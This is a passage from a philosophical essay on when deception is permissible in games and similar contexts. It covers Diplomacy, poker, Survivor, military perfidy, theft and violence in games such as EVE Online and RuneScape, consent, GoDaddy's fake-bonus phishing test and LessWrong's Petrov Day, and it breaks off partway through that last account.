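In *Deceit in Games*, Yorke disapproves of much more than dives. He thinks that lying is wrong inside games as well as outside them, that bluffing is at least morally suspect, and that feints are often out of keeping with what a game is supposed to test. He sees football, for example, as a test of how fast and accurately people can move a ball with their feet. He thinks winning is valuable because it usually shows some skill or quality worth having, which is why nobody could respect a grandmaster of Snakes and Ladders, a game of pure luck. Deceiving people takes skill, but so does cheating without getting caught, and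 we don't think better of a cheat for being good at it. Yorke calls winning at Diplomacy an "evil achievement" and thinks lying works there because few people expect anyone to act immorally to win something as trivial as a game.

Yorke is right that skill alone doesn't justify a deception. But cheating is wrong because the other players haven't permitted it, whereas Diplomacy players have at least read a rulebook that lets them say anything. They expect lies, even if they miss most of them. Yorke could reply that they shouldn't have agreed to such a game, but that criticism would apply to all seven players and wouldn't give England any special complaint against France.

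### Whether a player may deceive the referee

Hemmingsen (2020), in *Cheaters Never Prosper?*, argues that a few games allow players to deceive the referee. He begins with Suits's view that cheats can't win because they aren't really playing. But footballers deliberately foul one another and the match goes on, so Hemmingsen concludes that some ways of breaking the rules are part of a game. To tell which, he thinks we need to know the game's ethos, a shared way of interpreting its rules in light of its purpose. If football is a test of athletic excellence, a deliberate foul is part of football as long as it doesn't undermine that test.

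Hemmingsen rejects several possible purposes for games of pure chance and argues that, for people who play them only for the prize, the one remaining purpose is to win it. Roulette doesn't test any excellence, since only chance determines who wins, and it isn't usually a spectacle for an audience. Many people play for pleasure, but others play only for the money, and Hemmingsen doesn't think they are making a mistake.

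Suppose such a player moves the roulette ball with a magnet, and the croupier pays her because he thinks she has won fairly. On Hemmingsen's view, she has broken the rules but is still playing the game, because she respects the croupier's authority to decide who has won and gets him to hand over the money himself.

Hemmingsen says that far fewer breaches would count as part of the game where skill, an audience or friendship matters, so his argument doesn't help a diving footballer. The argument is also about what belongs to the game, and something can belong to a game and still wrong somebody. Its weakest step is from the player's purpose to the purpose of the game, because the casino takes part too, and it offers roulette to make money from fair spins. On Weimer's account, the player with the magnet would wrong the casino, because it never authorised her to deceive its croupier.

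### Oaths and a dead grandmother

Some lies work in a game because the hearer trusts the liar as a person. On the American television show Survivor, contestants live together in a remote place, vote each other out and compete for a million dollars. They constantly lie about how they will vote. In 2003 a contestant called Jon Dalton won the others' sympathy by arranging for a visiting friend to tell him, in front of them, the lie that his grandmother had died.

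Dalton has a reasonable defence. Everyone on the show knew that contestants lie, no rule banned lying about a grandmother's death, and a lot of money was at stake. Survivor also consists largely of making friends and betraying them, so its players can't easily separate the game from their personal feelings. It seems odd to let players fake a friendship for a month but forbid a brief lie about a bereavement.

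The case against Dalton is that the other contestants could have protected themselves only by behaving badly. Doubting a promise about a vote is ordinary caution, but a contestant who wrongly doubts that someone's grandmother has died has been cruel to a grieving man. The lie also makes things harder for the next contestant who gets real news of a death. The game would have been no worse without the lie, so Dalton can't say, as a poker player can, that he had to deceive people this way to play at all.

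Whether players may lie about a subject from outside the game depends on whether they have accepted lies about it. The players of Liar, Liar tell each other false stories about their own lives, and nobody is wronged. If the contestants had agreed beforehand to allow lies even about deaths in the family, there would be little to object to, but it is hard to believe that Dalton's rivals had accepted such a lie.

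An oath raises a slightly different problem. Suppose France tells England, "I swear on my children's lives that I'm going to Belgium." She is telling him that, for this one remark, she has stopped playing and is speaking as herself. If she then takes London, she has deceived him about her fleet and also about whether she was still playing.

A hardened player would answer that Diplomacy players may say anything they wish, so an oath is a move like any other. A group could play that way, and if false oaths were rare, people might still give oaths some weight. But the players would find it harder to tell each other anything seriously. If one of them felt ill and wanted to stop, the others might suspect a trick.

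In *Diplomacy*, an article of advice for players, Birsan recommends always describing a lie as told to a country and never to a person, as in "I had to lie to England, as it was in the interest of France." This keeps the lie inside the game, which may protect friendships. But Birsan also tells players to use the country's name when they say something negative and the person's own name when they say something positive. A player who follows this advice keeps her lies separate from her friendships while still using those friendships to win.

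### Ruses and perfidy in war

Soldiers also distinguish acceptable from unacceptable deception, although enemies haven't agreed to play a game. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, so an army may send false radio messages about where it will attack. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. This means leading him to believe that the law of war protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying his confidence. For example, soldiers may not raise a white flag in false surrender, or pretend to be wounded, to lure enemies into the open and kill them.

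Although the states that joined the treaty agreed to these rules, a conscript defending his village hasn't authorised the invaders to deceive him. It still seems all right for the invaders to use decoys and wrong for them to fake a surrender. Weimer's account would have to be extended considerably to explain either judgement.

Grotius, who rules out false promises even to an enemy, might say that a white flag is close to a promise. Shlomo Cohen (2016), in *Are There Moral Limits to Military Deception?*, rejects any explanation of this kind. He argues that the ethics of truthfulness places no limits on military deception, and that deceiving an enemy is wrong only when it violates the principle of not harming people who don't intend to harm us.

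This would apply to a white flag, because a soldier who comes forward to accept a surrender has stopped trying to kill the people surrendering, at least for the moment. If armies learn to expect false surrenders, they will shoot people who really are trying to give up. By contrast, a bluff can save lives. Cohen's example is the Byzantine general Belisarius, who bluffed the Persian king Chosroes into retreating and, in Cohen's view, no doubt prevented carnage.

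Cohen still thinks soldiers must not deceive people in these cases, so someone might object that he has reintroduced a duty to be truthful under another name. He grants that one could logically describe it as a very specific principle of truthfulness, but he thinks this would be confusing because the duty depends entirely on the deception's connection with harm.

Cohen's principle explains less about games. A Magic player who lies about her life total doesn't endanger anybody, and a bluff can cost Mike as much money as a false claim to four aces. Cohen mentions an exception that resembles a game. When master warriors fight only to prove their mastery, deception is out of place because it would spoil the proof. He thinks such a fight is closer to a lethal sport than to war, so its limits on deception can come from the purpose of the contest.

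### Whether statements about the game must be reliable

In war, as in games, people need a way to stop. A white flag is useless if it might be another ruse. This suggests a more general hypothesis, that players can be free to lie in a game only if they can rely on statements about the game.

Many of the bans fit this explanation. A Magic player who lies about her hand gives her opponent a problem to solve, but if she lies about her life total, he doesn't know what the problem is. Bridge players may mislead people with a bid because their opponents can find out what the bid is supposed to mean. A feint misleads the defender about what the attacker will do next, whereas a dive is in effect a false report to the referee about what has just happened. The-G's shout was a false report of the result. Game designers sometimes give this sort of reason too. In *July 2026 Tournament Rules Update & Changelog*,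 Vriss (2026) says that the card game Riftbound's rules on public information were clarified because communication and mutual understanding between players are "crucial".

Other bans don't fit this pattern. Bridge forbids hesitating over a singleton to mislead opponents, though the deception is about the player's cards, not the rules or the score. Poker TDA's ban on discussing live hands covers true remarks as well as false ones. *Magic*'s tournament rules forbid players to offer outside rewards for conceding a match, even if they intend to pay. Some of these rules may have been added just to close gaps. According to Card Player's *Why Does The World Series Of Poker Have Such Detailed Rules?*, the list of rules grows as people discover new gaps in it, so there is probably no single principle behind it.

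The hypothesis also requires more honesty than games need. In the card game Mao, experienced players refuse to explain the rules to newcomers, who have to work them out from the penalties they receive. The Magic player doesn't have to say what her Vampire Nighthawk does, because her opponent can ask a judge. In Cheat, a player who falsely announces three queens has to turn the cards over if somebody challenges her. Diplomacy players don't have to trust France to read out her orders honestly, because they can check the slip of paper she wrote them on.

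Games need a reliable way to establish what the rules are and what has happened, and honest statements are only one way to do this. They matter most when nobody can check. Only the two partners in a bridge partnership know their private understandings, so opponents have to rely on what the partners tell them. A referee may see a fall only once. At a poker showdown, though, anyone can look at the cards, which may be why people still argue about The-G.

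A single lie about the game can wrong a player even though the game will survive it. If France tells a beginner at Diplomacy that fleets can't enter London, she wrongs him because he accepted the other players' lies on the understanding that he knew what game he was playing, and her lie makes that understanding false. He was prepared to doubt what she said about her plans but had no reason to doubt what she said about the rules. The same goes for someone who thinks that play has stopped, as Mike did when he called, and perhaps for someone whose opponent is a computer program claiming to be human.

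Dalton's lie that his grandmother was dead is harder to classify. It wasn't about the rules, the votes or whether the game was still going on, and the other contestants knew what show they were on. They could have relied on everything they were told about Survivor and still have believed the lie.

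## Why lying and not theft or violence

If Jon Dalton had stolen a rival's watch instead of inventing a death in his family, nobody would need to ask whether the other contestants had accepted it. Players often argue about which lies are fair in a game, but hardly ever about which thefts or beatings are. Even so, the claim that agreeing to play can permit lies but can't permit theft or violence is false as it stands.

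### Games that permit blows and theft

The rules of boxing reward punches to the head. In EVE Online, where players build spaceships, trade and fight, they also rob each other. *Good Violence, Bad Violence* (Nguyen and Zagal, 2016) describes the game as notorious for scams and betrayals. Its developer advises players not to trust one another because scams and theft are common. Suppose someone works for another player's company for months, gains access to the hangar and steals all the ships. The owner may be furious, but the thief has played EVE much as others do.

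This permission doesn't extend outside the game. RuneScape is an online fantasy game in which players collect treasure and trade it. In September 2007 two of its players cycled up to a thirteen-year-old Dutch boy on his way home and demanded his coins and items. According to Dommering (2013), in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*, the boy refused, so they threatened him and made him come to one of their houses. When he still refused, they punched and kicked him in the head and chest, choked him, stood on him and threatened him with knives. He logged in, and they moved a virtual amulet and mask from his account to one of theirs.

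In January 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a conviction for stealing a virtual amulet and mask from a boy and ordered the offender to do 144 hours of community service, according to AP's *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012). The offender's lawyer had argued that the items weren't tangible goods. The court answered that they had real value for the players, who put time and effort into getting them, and that the boy alone had controlled them until the attackers took that control away. It didn't matter that Jagex, the company behind the online game, still owned them.

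The defence also argued that taking things from other players is the point of RuneScape. *Dutch Supreme Court Rules Virtual Objects Are Legal Property* (Reynolds, 2012) reports that the court agreed but held that the taking in this case fell outside the context of the game. But *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* (2013) describes RuneScape as a game whose rules don't allow stealing and whose design is meant to make it impossible. Both may be right, if players could win each other's items in a fight but not steal them.

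Inside the game, one character handed another an amulet, which players are free to do. The attack took place in a house, and opening a RuneScape account doesn't mean agreeing to be kicked in the head. Dommering thinks theft was the wrong label, partly because the line between goods and data is so unclear. But he disputes only which crime the attackers committed, and doesn't suggest that they were just playing.

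An English case involves the same game but no violence. In *R v Andrew Lakeman* (Court of Appeal, 2026), prosecutors accuse a Jagex developer of getting into 68 players' accounts and selling about 705 billion of their gold pieces, worth £543,123 on a market that Jagex forbids. The court had to decide only whether gold pieces can be stolen, not whether he stole them, and it held that they can. According to the security company Bitdefender's summary of the ruling, the test is whether someone can dishonestly take the gold from a player, not whether the player owns it under the licence. An EVE player might be proud of talking 68 others out of their savings, but someone who gets into accounts through the publisher's own systems isn't playing the game.

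So games can permit hitting and a kind of theft as well as lies. We still need to explain why it takes so little to permit lies. People let strangers lie to them in a board game after ten minutes with the rules. Hitting usually requires gloves and a referee, and games that allow taking limit it to things that exist only in the game or that the players have staked.

### Whether each game just lists what it permits

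Perhaps each game permits certain acts between players, and Diplomacy permits lies but not theft or violence. Nguyen and Zagal point out that a punch in the face would be wrong in chess but is proper in boxing. On this view, a Diplomacy player may not take another player's wallet because the players never agreed to allow it.

This is true, but players can't settle everything with a list. A reader asked the website AskPhilosophers whether a footballer may kick the ball hard at the face of someone standing in front of the goal, since no rule forbids it. Burnham and Marino (2006) both replied that consent is what usually makes rough play acceptable. But Marino added that it would be immoral to do this in order to hurt someone, and Burnham noted that players have faced prosecution for especially violent tackles.

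Worse, people can put terrible things on the list. Randall (2020), in *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics*, discusses a proposal by Tony Pfaff and Jeffrey Tiel that espionage is a kind of game. They argue that intelligence officers accept deception and blackmail by joining, much as American footballers accept tackles. Randall objects that torture was also among the "rules of the game" of espionage and court intrigue in sixteenth-century England. If taking part implies consent to whatever the other players usually do, then a courtier who joined in had consented to torture.

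Pfaff and Tiel could answer that few courtiers really agreed to this, and that many couldn't safely leave. But it still seems wrong to torture a spy who signed up for the money, knowing that both sides torture their prisoners.

English law also limits the violence that people can consent to. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords upheld, by three votes to two, the convictions of a group of men who had injured one another in private, consensual sadomasochistic sessions. The majority held that consent is no defence to causing actual bodily harm, meaning an injury that is more than trifling, unless the activity falls under an exception such as surgery, tattooing or properly conducted sport. A boxer can therefore lawfully break his opponent's nose, but two men who agree to settle a quarrel with their fists in a car park may both be committing a crime. Lord Mustill, who dissented, thought that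 boxing was lawful only because society chooses to tolerate it. A court would be unlikely to accept punching as properly conducted sport if Diplomacy players added it to their house rules.

It is less clear whether morality has the same limit. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, separates defects in how someone came to consent, such as threats or missing information, from limits on what anyone can consent to. Philosophers disagree about whether people can validly consent to torture or death. Those who think they can't usually argue on paternalistic grounds that agreeing to torture almost never does anyone any good, so morality protects people from their own decision. Hyams thinks paternalism explains some of the limits but not why fraud or threats can undermine consent.

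Burnham mentions a non-paternalistic reason why players' consent may not permit violence. If violence in sport makes people more willing to accept it elsewhere, the players are consenting on behalf of others who haven't agreed to anything.

A lie about a fleet falls well below the limit in *Brown*, which helps explain why players can permit it so casually. But a light shove and the loss of forty pounds also fall well below it.

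### Whether permitted theft is still theft

One explanation for why games can permit lies but not theft is that taking something counts as theft only if the owner hasn't agreed to it. If England tells France to help herself to forty pounds and she does, she hasn't stolen anything. Lies and blows are different because agreeing to them doesn't remove their effects. A punch still hurts a boxer who has agreed to it, and if England has agreed to hear lies, he still ends up with a false belief about Belgium.

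The explanation doesn't separate lying from violence, since consent removes neither the blow nor the false belief. Consent also doesn't always turn theft into a gift in law. The Court of Appeal cites *R v Hinks*, in which a woman accepted large sums from a man of limited intelligence. The House of Lords held that accepting property can be theft even if the transfer is valid in civil law. The case shows that someone's agreement can count for very little when another person exploits him, but it hardly shows that France would steal from England by accepting a present.

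EVE is a better counterexample. The owner of the ships didn't hand them over, and he would have stopped the thief if he had noticed. He had accepted only that people might try. People could play the same sort of game with real money. Suppose everyone at a party carries forty pounds in an outside pocket and may pick anyone else's pocket until midnight, keeping whatever they get. France takes England's forty pounds while he is trying to guard it. He didn't give her the money, and he is annoyed to lose it, but he has no grounds for complaint.

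Someone could say that this isn't really theft, and Black says much the same about false promises in Diplomacy, but France deceives England whatever we call it. In both games, each player has agreed to let the others try something that he will do his best to prevent. So players can permit taking wallets too, but at an ordinary Diplomacy table they haven't given France that permission. The question is then why players hardly ever want to give it.

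### Whether the harm ends with the game

A natural answer is that people can be relaxed about losses that end with the game. England's false belief about Belgium is gone by the next turn, and his lost centre doesn't matter once the game is over, whereas a bruise or a missing wallet still matters afterwards.

But money lost to a bluff doesn't come back, while a bruise heals. If England folds the best hand because France has bet heavily on nothing, and he loses £200, the money is gone just as surely as if she had taken it from his coat. The difference is that he put the £200 into the pot himself. He knew the most the hand could cost him before he decided whether to play it, whereas a pickpocket could take whatever was in his wallet.

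Friendships are harder to stake in this way. In *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) says that he won a game through an enforceable side contract, and that he lost a friend and was accused of cheating as a result. The friend may have resented the contract more than any lie. A commenter on the post, who had played a few dozen games at college, didn't think lying in the game was evil, but he and his friends would have considered an enforceable side deal cheating. Still, some people do lose friends over ordinary lies in Diplomacy. Nobody chooses beforehand how much of a friendship to risk, and if two players no longer speak, it is odd to say that the lie was fine because its effects ended with the game.

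The liar may have been only unwise, since the friend knew what Diplomacy was like. If so, a lie can be permissible even when it does lasting harm, while a shove isn't allowed even when it leaves no mark. So whether the harm lasts matters less than whether the players could see roughly how much they stood to lose, as they usually can when the lie is about a fleet.

### How beating someone can be good for them

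Nguyen and Zagal explain why losses within a game matter less and how inflicting them can do some good. They begin by claiming that competition is a form of violence, which they define broadly as any attempt to frustrate what someone else is trying to do. "Significant violence" attacks what a person needs in order to act at all, above all her body. "Mere violence" frustrates only a particular plan, as when a chess player takes her opponent's queen. They think mere violence is also bad unless something transforms it.

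Consent can transform a violent act. This point comes from Weimer, who in 2012 described a boxing match as a kind of trade. Each boxer wants to use his skills and needs an opponent, so each agrees to be the other's. When one throws a punch, he is helping the other use his skills.

Nguyen and Zagal think this leaves something out, and they draw on Suits to supply it. A marathon runner adopts the goal of reaching the finish line because she wants the struggle, not because she has any use for being at that spot. Someone who tries to beat her makes the struggle better, so he helps her get what she wants by opposing her temporary goal. How well this works depends on the game's design and on whether the game and the opponent suit her psychologically.

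They give several cases in which consent isn't enough to make a contest good for the players. Two people could agree to insult each other until one of them cries, but the contest won't be good for either of them if the insults aren't interesting obstacles. An expert who seeks out beginners and crushes them at chess isn't giving them a struggle worth having. In some shooting games, a player can wait where her opponents reappear after dying and kill them before they can react. The rules usually allow this, but her victims hate it. Conversely, a man who secretly removes good cards from his wife's Magic deck to give her a closer game provides a worthwhile struggle without her consent.

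The problem players come to solve explains better than a list of permitted acts why a punch belongs in boxing and a lie belongs in Diplomacy. The person playing England came to work out which of the six other players to believe, and France gives him that problem when she lies about Belgium. If she takes his wallet, she gives him a problem he didn't want and that has nothing to do with the game. In a game of picking pockets, she could take it, because guarding his money would be part of what he came to do.

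But the account is about what makes competition good, and an act can fall short of that without wronging anyone. If a grandmaster meets a beginner in an open tournament and beats him in twelve moves, the beginner hasn't had much of a struggle, but he has no complaint. Nguyen and Zagal say that players who avoid either consent or a good fit are "ethically flawed". That seems fair for someone who seeks out beginners because she enjoys humiliating them, but harsh for a grandmaster who merely plays whoever sits down. If England turns out to hate lies but knew that he would hear them, France's lie does him no good. It may be unkind of her to go on lying to him for three hours, but it doesn't follow that she violates any of his rights.

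Nguyen and Zagal also grant that high-stakes poker may involve significant violence. A player who loses his rent money to a bluff loses more than his plan to win the hand, even if he bet it freely.

### Doubting a lie and dodging a blow

Lies also seem to leave people more room to protect themselves. England could have doubted France, asked Germany what she had told him, or ordered his fleet home just in case. If she had held his wrist while he was trying to write, good judgement wouldn't have helped him. On this explanation, a lie only gives the hearer a bad reason to act, which he is free to reject, whereas force works whatever he thinks.

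A Kantian would draw the opposite conclusion. When France holds England's wrist, he knows what she is doing and his will is still his own. When she lies to him, she uses his will for her own ends. The more carefully he reasons from the false premise about Belgium, the more likely he is to send his fleet to the wrong place. Nguyen and Zagal mention Barbara Herman's suggestion that, for a Kantian, coercion, which tries to control another person's will, is a distinct wrong from violence, which tries to obstruct it. A successful lie looks more like control than obstruction.

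The Kantian seems right about most lies. Lying to a patient about his diagnosis may take more control of his life away from him than blocking his way to the clinic for a minute. But a Diplomacy player has offered his judgement for the others to attack, as a boxer has offered his body. He wants to find out whether he can judge well while six people try to mislead him, and he can't find out unless they are allowed to try.

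The boxer is also the best counterexample to the original explanation, which relies on the victim's chance of defending himself. Victims of force or theft can often do so, as when a boxer slips a punch he sees coming or England keeps a hand over his pocket at the party. A victim of a lie sometimes can't, such as a beginner who hears from France that fleets can't enter London and has no reason to check. So the chance of defending oneself doesn't distinguish lies from blows or theft. It matters more whether the game is about that kind of defence. Caution about promises is part of playing Diplomacy well, but physical strength isn't.

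### What a game needs in order to exist

Finally, some games need hidden information, but none seems to need real theft, such as stealing another player's wallet. Poker wouldn't work if everyone's cards lay face up, and players in Diplomacy couldn't surprise each other if they had to announce their orders truthfully beforehand.

This fits Shiffrin's view that a suspended context excuses only the falsehoods it needs. But hidden information doesn't require lies. Bridge players hide their cards but may not make misleading remarks about them. A player who commented on Alexander's post mentions versions of Diplomacy without talk, and in those France could still mislead England by where she moved her fleet. She needs to lie only if the players want a game of negotiation in which anyone may turn out to be lying. That is a good thing to want, but they could have chosen a different kind of game.

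The explanation doesn't rule out violence either, because boxing needs punches as much as poker needs hidden cards. A game's need for something doesn't justify it by itself. Russian roulette needs a loaded revolver, and the revolver is a reason not to play. The game must also be worth what it does to the players, and it easily meets that condition if the most anyone loses is an evening and some pride.

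The game of picking pockets needs players to take money from each other, but it doesn't need them to do so without permission. So no game needs real theft, but only because we don't call it theft when the players have allowed it.

Bringing in things from outside can also ruin a game without wronging anyone in particular. Another commenter points out that if players could make contracts backed by outside resources, they could also pay each other cash for cooperation, which "would break the game pretty badly". If France gives Germany ten pounds to support a French attack on England, Germany is happy and nobody has been robbed. But England can no longer win by negotiating better, only by being richer. Diplomacy players therefore have a reason to keep out both theft and payments of money, and that reason doesn't apply to lies about the board.

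### Thinkers who allowed killing but not lying

Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all held that killing is sometimes permissible and that lying never is, so they would have doubted that players can permit lies so easily just because lying is less serious than theft or violence. In *On Lying*, Augustine praises Firmus, a bishop who was hiding a fugitive and told the emperor's officers that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and who kept to this under torture. Yet Augustine thought that a soldier who kills on lawful orders isn't guilty of murder. Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologiae*, let people kill an attacker if they aimed only to save themselves, and he let a starving man take someone else's bread, but he wouldn't let either of them lie. Kant wrote that one mustn't lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, but also that the state must put murderers to death.

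The law of war also treats some lies as worse than violence, since a soldier may shoot an enemy but may not lure him out with a false surrender.

But an act can be absolutely forbidden without being especially bad. Aquinas thought lies told in jest or to help someone were usually minor sins, whereas theft and murder were grave ones. Lying differed from them because no circumstances could turn it into something else. He said that taking bread in extreme need isn't properly theft, and he thought an execution isn't murder. But in his view, someone who says the opposite of what she thinks has lied, whatever her reasons.

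None of the three was talking about consent, either. They permitted killing because of what the person had done or because someone with authority ordered it, not because he had agreed to die. All three condemned suicide, so they would hardly have let a player consent to being killed. So their ranking doesn't show that lies are harder to permit in a game than blows are. It counts against France only if they are right that a lie wrongs someone besides the hearer, such as God or, for Kant, the liar herself.

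Aquinas approved of ambushes, because a commander needn't tell the enemy what he intends, but he didn't approve of telling the enemy falsehoods. His view would let someone playing France in Diplomacy conceal her plans but not lie about them.

### Five acts at one Diplomacy table

Suppose France promises England that she will leave London alone, while planning to take it. Each of the five explanations permits this, or at least doesn't count against it. The rules allow the lie and England agreed to them, though his agreement doesn't keep him from being fooled. His loss will end with the evening, he is free to doubt her, and the players want a game in which promises can be false. Even a strictly honest person can accept the lie. A commenter on Alexander's post, who wasn't playing herself, said that anyone who joined a game of Diplomacy without an agreement beforehand had waived the right to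 complete honesty from her. She added that she wouldn't lie to anyone she had reason to think hadn't waived it.

Now suppose that England has doubted the promise and written an order bringing his fleet home from the North Sea. France copies his handwriting and replaces his order with one that sends the fleet to Norway. This is deception too. Nobody is hurt or loses money, and the effects end with the game, so if lies in Diplomacy were fine just because the harm doesn't last, the forgery would be fine as well. But the rules have each player write the orders for his own pieces, and nobody has let France write England's. He had no chance to doubt her, because she didn't tell him anything. After the false promise he could still decide where to send his fleet, but the forgery took that decision away from him, as physical force would have.

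Reading England's private notes is a more doubtful case. While he is in the kitchen, France opens the notebook where he has written his plans with Germany. She doesn't deceive him by looking, and in English law she doesn't steal anything. The Court of Appeal explains that knowledge isn't property, partly because acquiring it doesn't deprive anyone else of it. The court discusses a student who took an exam paper, read the questions and put it back. He had plainly cheated, but he was not guilty of stealing the questions.

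France probably had too, and the need for hidden information best explains why. England and Germany can surprise her only if she can't look up their plans, and players have little reason to learn to tell who is lying if they can read the answer in a notebook. So the same need that helps justify her bluffs also counts against her reading England's notebook. Some groups might enjoy a game that allows spying, and then England would be responsible for taking his notebook with him. But an agreement to allow spying on plans wouldn't cover reading a letter to his sister in the same notebook.

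The wallet in England's coat is a simpler case. The players didn't agree to let anyone take it, he hadn't staked what was in it, and the game doesn't need it. A house rule could change that, though sensible players would want to know beforehand how much they could lose. Suppose France takes the wallet only to rattle him and means to return it at midnight. His loss won't outlast the game, and in English law she isn't a thief, because theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently. It is still wrong, because he accepted that she might worry him with false rumours about Germany but never agreed to let her do it by taking his bank cards.

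Suppose France shoves England aside in the hallway so that she can talk to Germany first. He isn't hurt, he might have dodged, and losing London would bother him for longer. Rugby players shove each other much harder, and they have agreed to it in the same way that Diplomacy players have agreed to be lied to. But the Diplomacy players haven't agreed to shoving, and they have no reason to, because none of them came to find out who is strongest. England could learn to watch out for shoves as well as lies, but that would only distract him from working out whether France was lying.

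## When the person deceived is not playing

Suppose that during a game of Diplomacy, the sister of the man playing England comes to the door to drive him home. He is in the kitchen with Germany. France needs him to stay for one more turn because nobody else believes her promises, so she tells his sister that he left an hour ago. The sister drives across town to an empty flat. France might say that she lied to win, and that Diplomacy players may say anything they wish.

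The sister isn't a player. When England sat down to play, he gave up his own claim against being deceived, but he couldn't give up hers. She didn't assume the risk either, because she didn't know anyone was playing a game.

If France had honestly mistaken the sister for a late replacement for Italy, she would be less to blame, but she still wouldn't have the sister's permission. Dougherty describes a view of consent that makes a similar distinction. On this view, whether someone's consent is valid depends on what she understood, while how much to blame the other person can depend on what that person knew. The same would apply to an AI agent that mistook a real situation for a test.

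Dougherty begins with the real case of Ana Margarita Martinez, who lived in Florida and thought that her husband, Juan Pablo Roque, was a fellow Cuban dissident. He disappeared, and a few days later he revealed on television from Havana that he was a spy. She sued Cuba, which didn't contest the case, and won millions of dollars. She claimed, in part, that she hadn't validly consented to sex with him, which Dougherty calls controversial. It is much clearer that Roque had no permission to deceive her. Even if Pfaff and Tiel are right that intelligence officers accept deception by joining a kind of game, Martinez had never joined that game.

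### What it takes to share a game

Someone shares the frame of a game if she knows that a game is on and that the others know it too, can decline to play or stop, and risks only what the game puts at stake. If she doesn't know about the game, all three defences of France fail. England's sister had waived nothing and had not knowingly taken a risk. France also lied to her, because France wanted her to take the statement as an ordinary report and believe it.

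What people know about each other is easier to overlook. *When is Lying Lying?* (2007), a blog post, discusses friends who tell tall stories to see how long it takes someone to challenge them, though nobody ever said "let's play". If everyone knows about the habit, and knows that the others do, they have a game without having named it. But suppose a man tells a friend that he once wrestled a bear. She has known for years that he makes things up, but he thinks she believes him, so they lack the shared knowledge that would make it a game.

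He is lying on Fallis's definition, because he thinks the norm of truthfulness is in effect. She has never told him that she doesn't mind, so if consent requires communication, she hasn't consented. Still, she knew what dinner with him would be like, so she assumed the risk of being lied to and can hardly complain. He is a bit like someone who takes a book from a friend's shelf without asking, when the friend had already decided to give it to him.

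The same post mentions a radio quiz in which three panellists tell outlandish stories and a caller has to guess which one is true. Suppose somebody forces a man to take part. He knows that two of the stories are false, so plausibly the panellists still aren't lying to him. But he hasn't freely waived anything or voluntarily taken a risk, and he has a serious complaint against whoever made him play. Now suppose he phones in freely, and the producers send his answer to his employer as a test of his judgement. He agreed to hear false stories when he thought only a small prize was at stake, so he didn't agree to hear them at the risk of his job.

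Being able to leave at any moment may be too much to require. Sun's *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* discusses a woman who expected to lose her nerve at the top of a cliff and told her boyfriend beforehand to push her off no matter what. A Diplomacy player who promises not to quit before midnight makes a similar commitment on a smaller scale. It probably matters more that he could have refused at the start, and that he can still leave if something goes badly wrong.

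### A bonus that didn't exist

On 14 December 2020 GoDaddy, an American company that registers web addresses, emailed its staff about a one-time holiday bonus of $650 and asked them to fill in their details by the 18th to receive it in time. Two days later, according to The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020), the chief security officer wrote to tell those who had clicked that they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake their security training. Phishing is fraud in which criminals pose as a trusted sender to get passwords and other information.

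About 500 people clicked. The Copper Courier later reported that Bhutani, the chief executive, put this at 10 per cent of those who got the email, which implies about 5,000 recipients. GoDaddy may have deceived more or fewer than 500 people. Some may have believed in the bonus but not clicked, and others may have clicked out of suspicion, to see where the link went.

CBS News' *GoDaddy apologizes for "insensitive" phishing email offering bonuses to employees* reports that GoDaddy said it had apologised to employees who found the test insensitive. Bhutani told staff at a meeting that they were right to be angry, but he didn't formally apologise there. In its statement, GoDaddy regretted the test's insensitivity but not the deception. Tribune Publishing, a newspaper company, had sent its staff a similar false offer of $5,000 to $10,000 that September, and it also apologised for the choice of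 topic.

A defender of GoDaddy could say that the staff accepted such tests when they took the job. They had to retake the training, so presumably they had already learned that criminals send emails like this one, but that doesn't mean they knew their employer might send one. Some companies do tell people. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) told its employees that its awareness campaign included phishing exercises, and employees in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) also knew in general that they might get simulated phishing emails.

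Neither study treats this knowledge as consent. The first reports that there was no informed consent, and the researchers in the second got an exemption from obtaining it. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) answers the worry about consent by noting that the organisation already ran such exercises regularly. That shows only that the practice was normal there. Strudler's passenger also knows that Marcello sometimes drives drunk, but that knowledge isn't consent. An employee who dislikes the tests can usually avoid them only by resigning. That was a lot to ask of GoDaddy's employees in December 2020, after the company had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people during the pandemic.

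An employee who knows about the tests may still accept the risk of falling for one, if it is fair to expose her to that risk. GoDaddy said that its email imitated real attacks, and a criminal would be willing to promise a bonus. But the company could have tested people with a fake parcel notice, which would have embarrassed those who fell for it without making them think they had $650 to spend. In *Lateral Phishing*, a committee reviews and approves the emails before anyone sends them. GoDaddy also used a godaddy.com address. Employees depend on their employer to tell them what it will pay them, so the email was more like a false statement about the rules than a bluff.

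GoDaddy has a better defence that doesn't depend on consent. Teaching staff to recognise fraud protects customers, and a data breach reported earlier that year had affected 28,000 of them. Protecting customers may outweigh the reason against deceiving staff, much as keeping a drunk driver off the road outweighs the reason against lying about his keys. But this defence justifies only as much deception as the training needs, and it is hard to see why GoDaddy had to falsely promise staff a bonus to train them.

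GoDaddy could also have asked employees each year to agree to receive fake emails, including ones about pay, as researchers ask volunteers to authorize deception. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* argues that people who expect deception behave differently. That is a good reason not to announce a particular test, but a weaker reason not to ask for general permission, because the staff in that study already knew such tests happened.

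### Petrov Day on LessWrong

GoDaddy knew that it was running a test, but members of the online forum LessWrong disagreed about whether they were playing a game at all. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. Pace marked the anniversary in 2020 by sending 270 members personal codes that would take down the site's front page for 24 hours (Pace, 2020, *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*). He told them he had picked people he thought he could rely on not to use the codes.

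In *On Destroying the World*, one of these members, Chris_Leong (2020), describes what followed. After he asked online whether he should press the button, he got a message from an account with "admin" in its name. The sender told him that he belonged to a special group of 30, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. He entered his code about seven minutes later, and the front page went down. The sender was a friend who had nothing to do with running the site.

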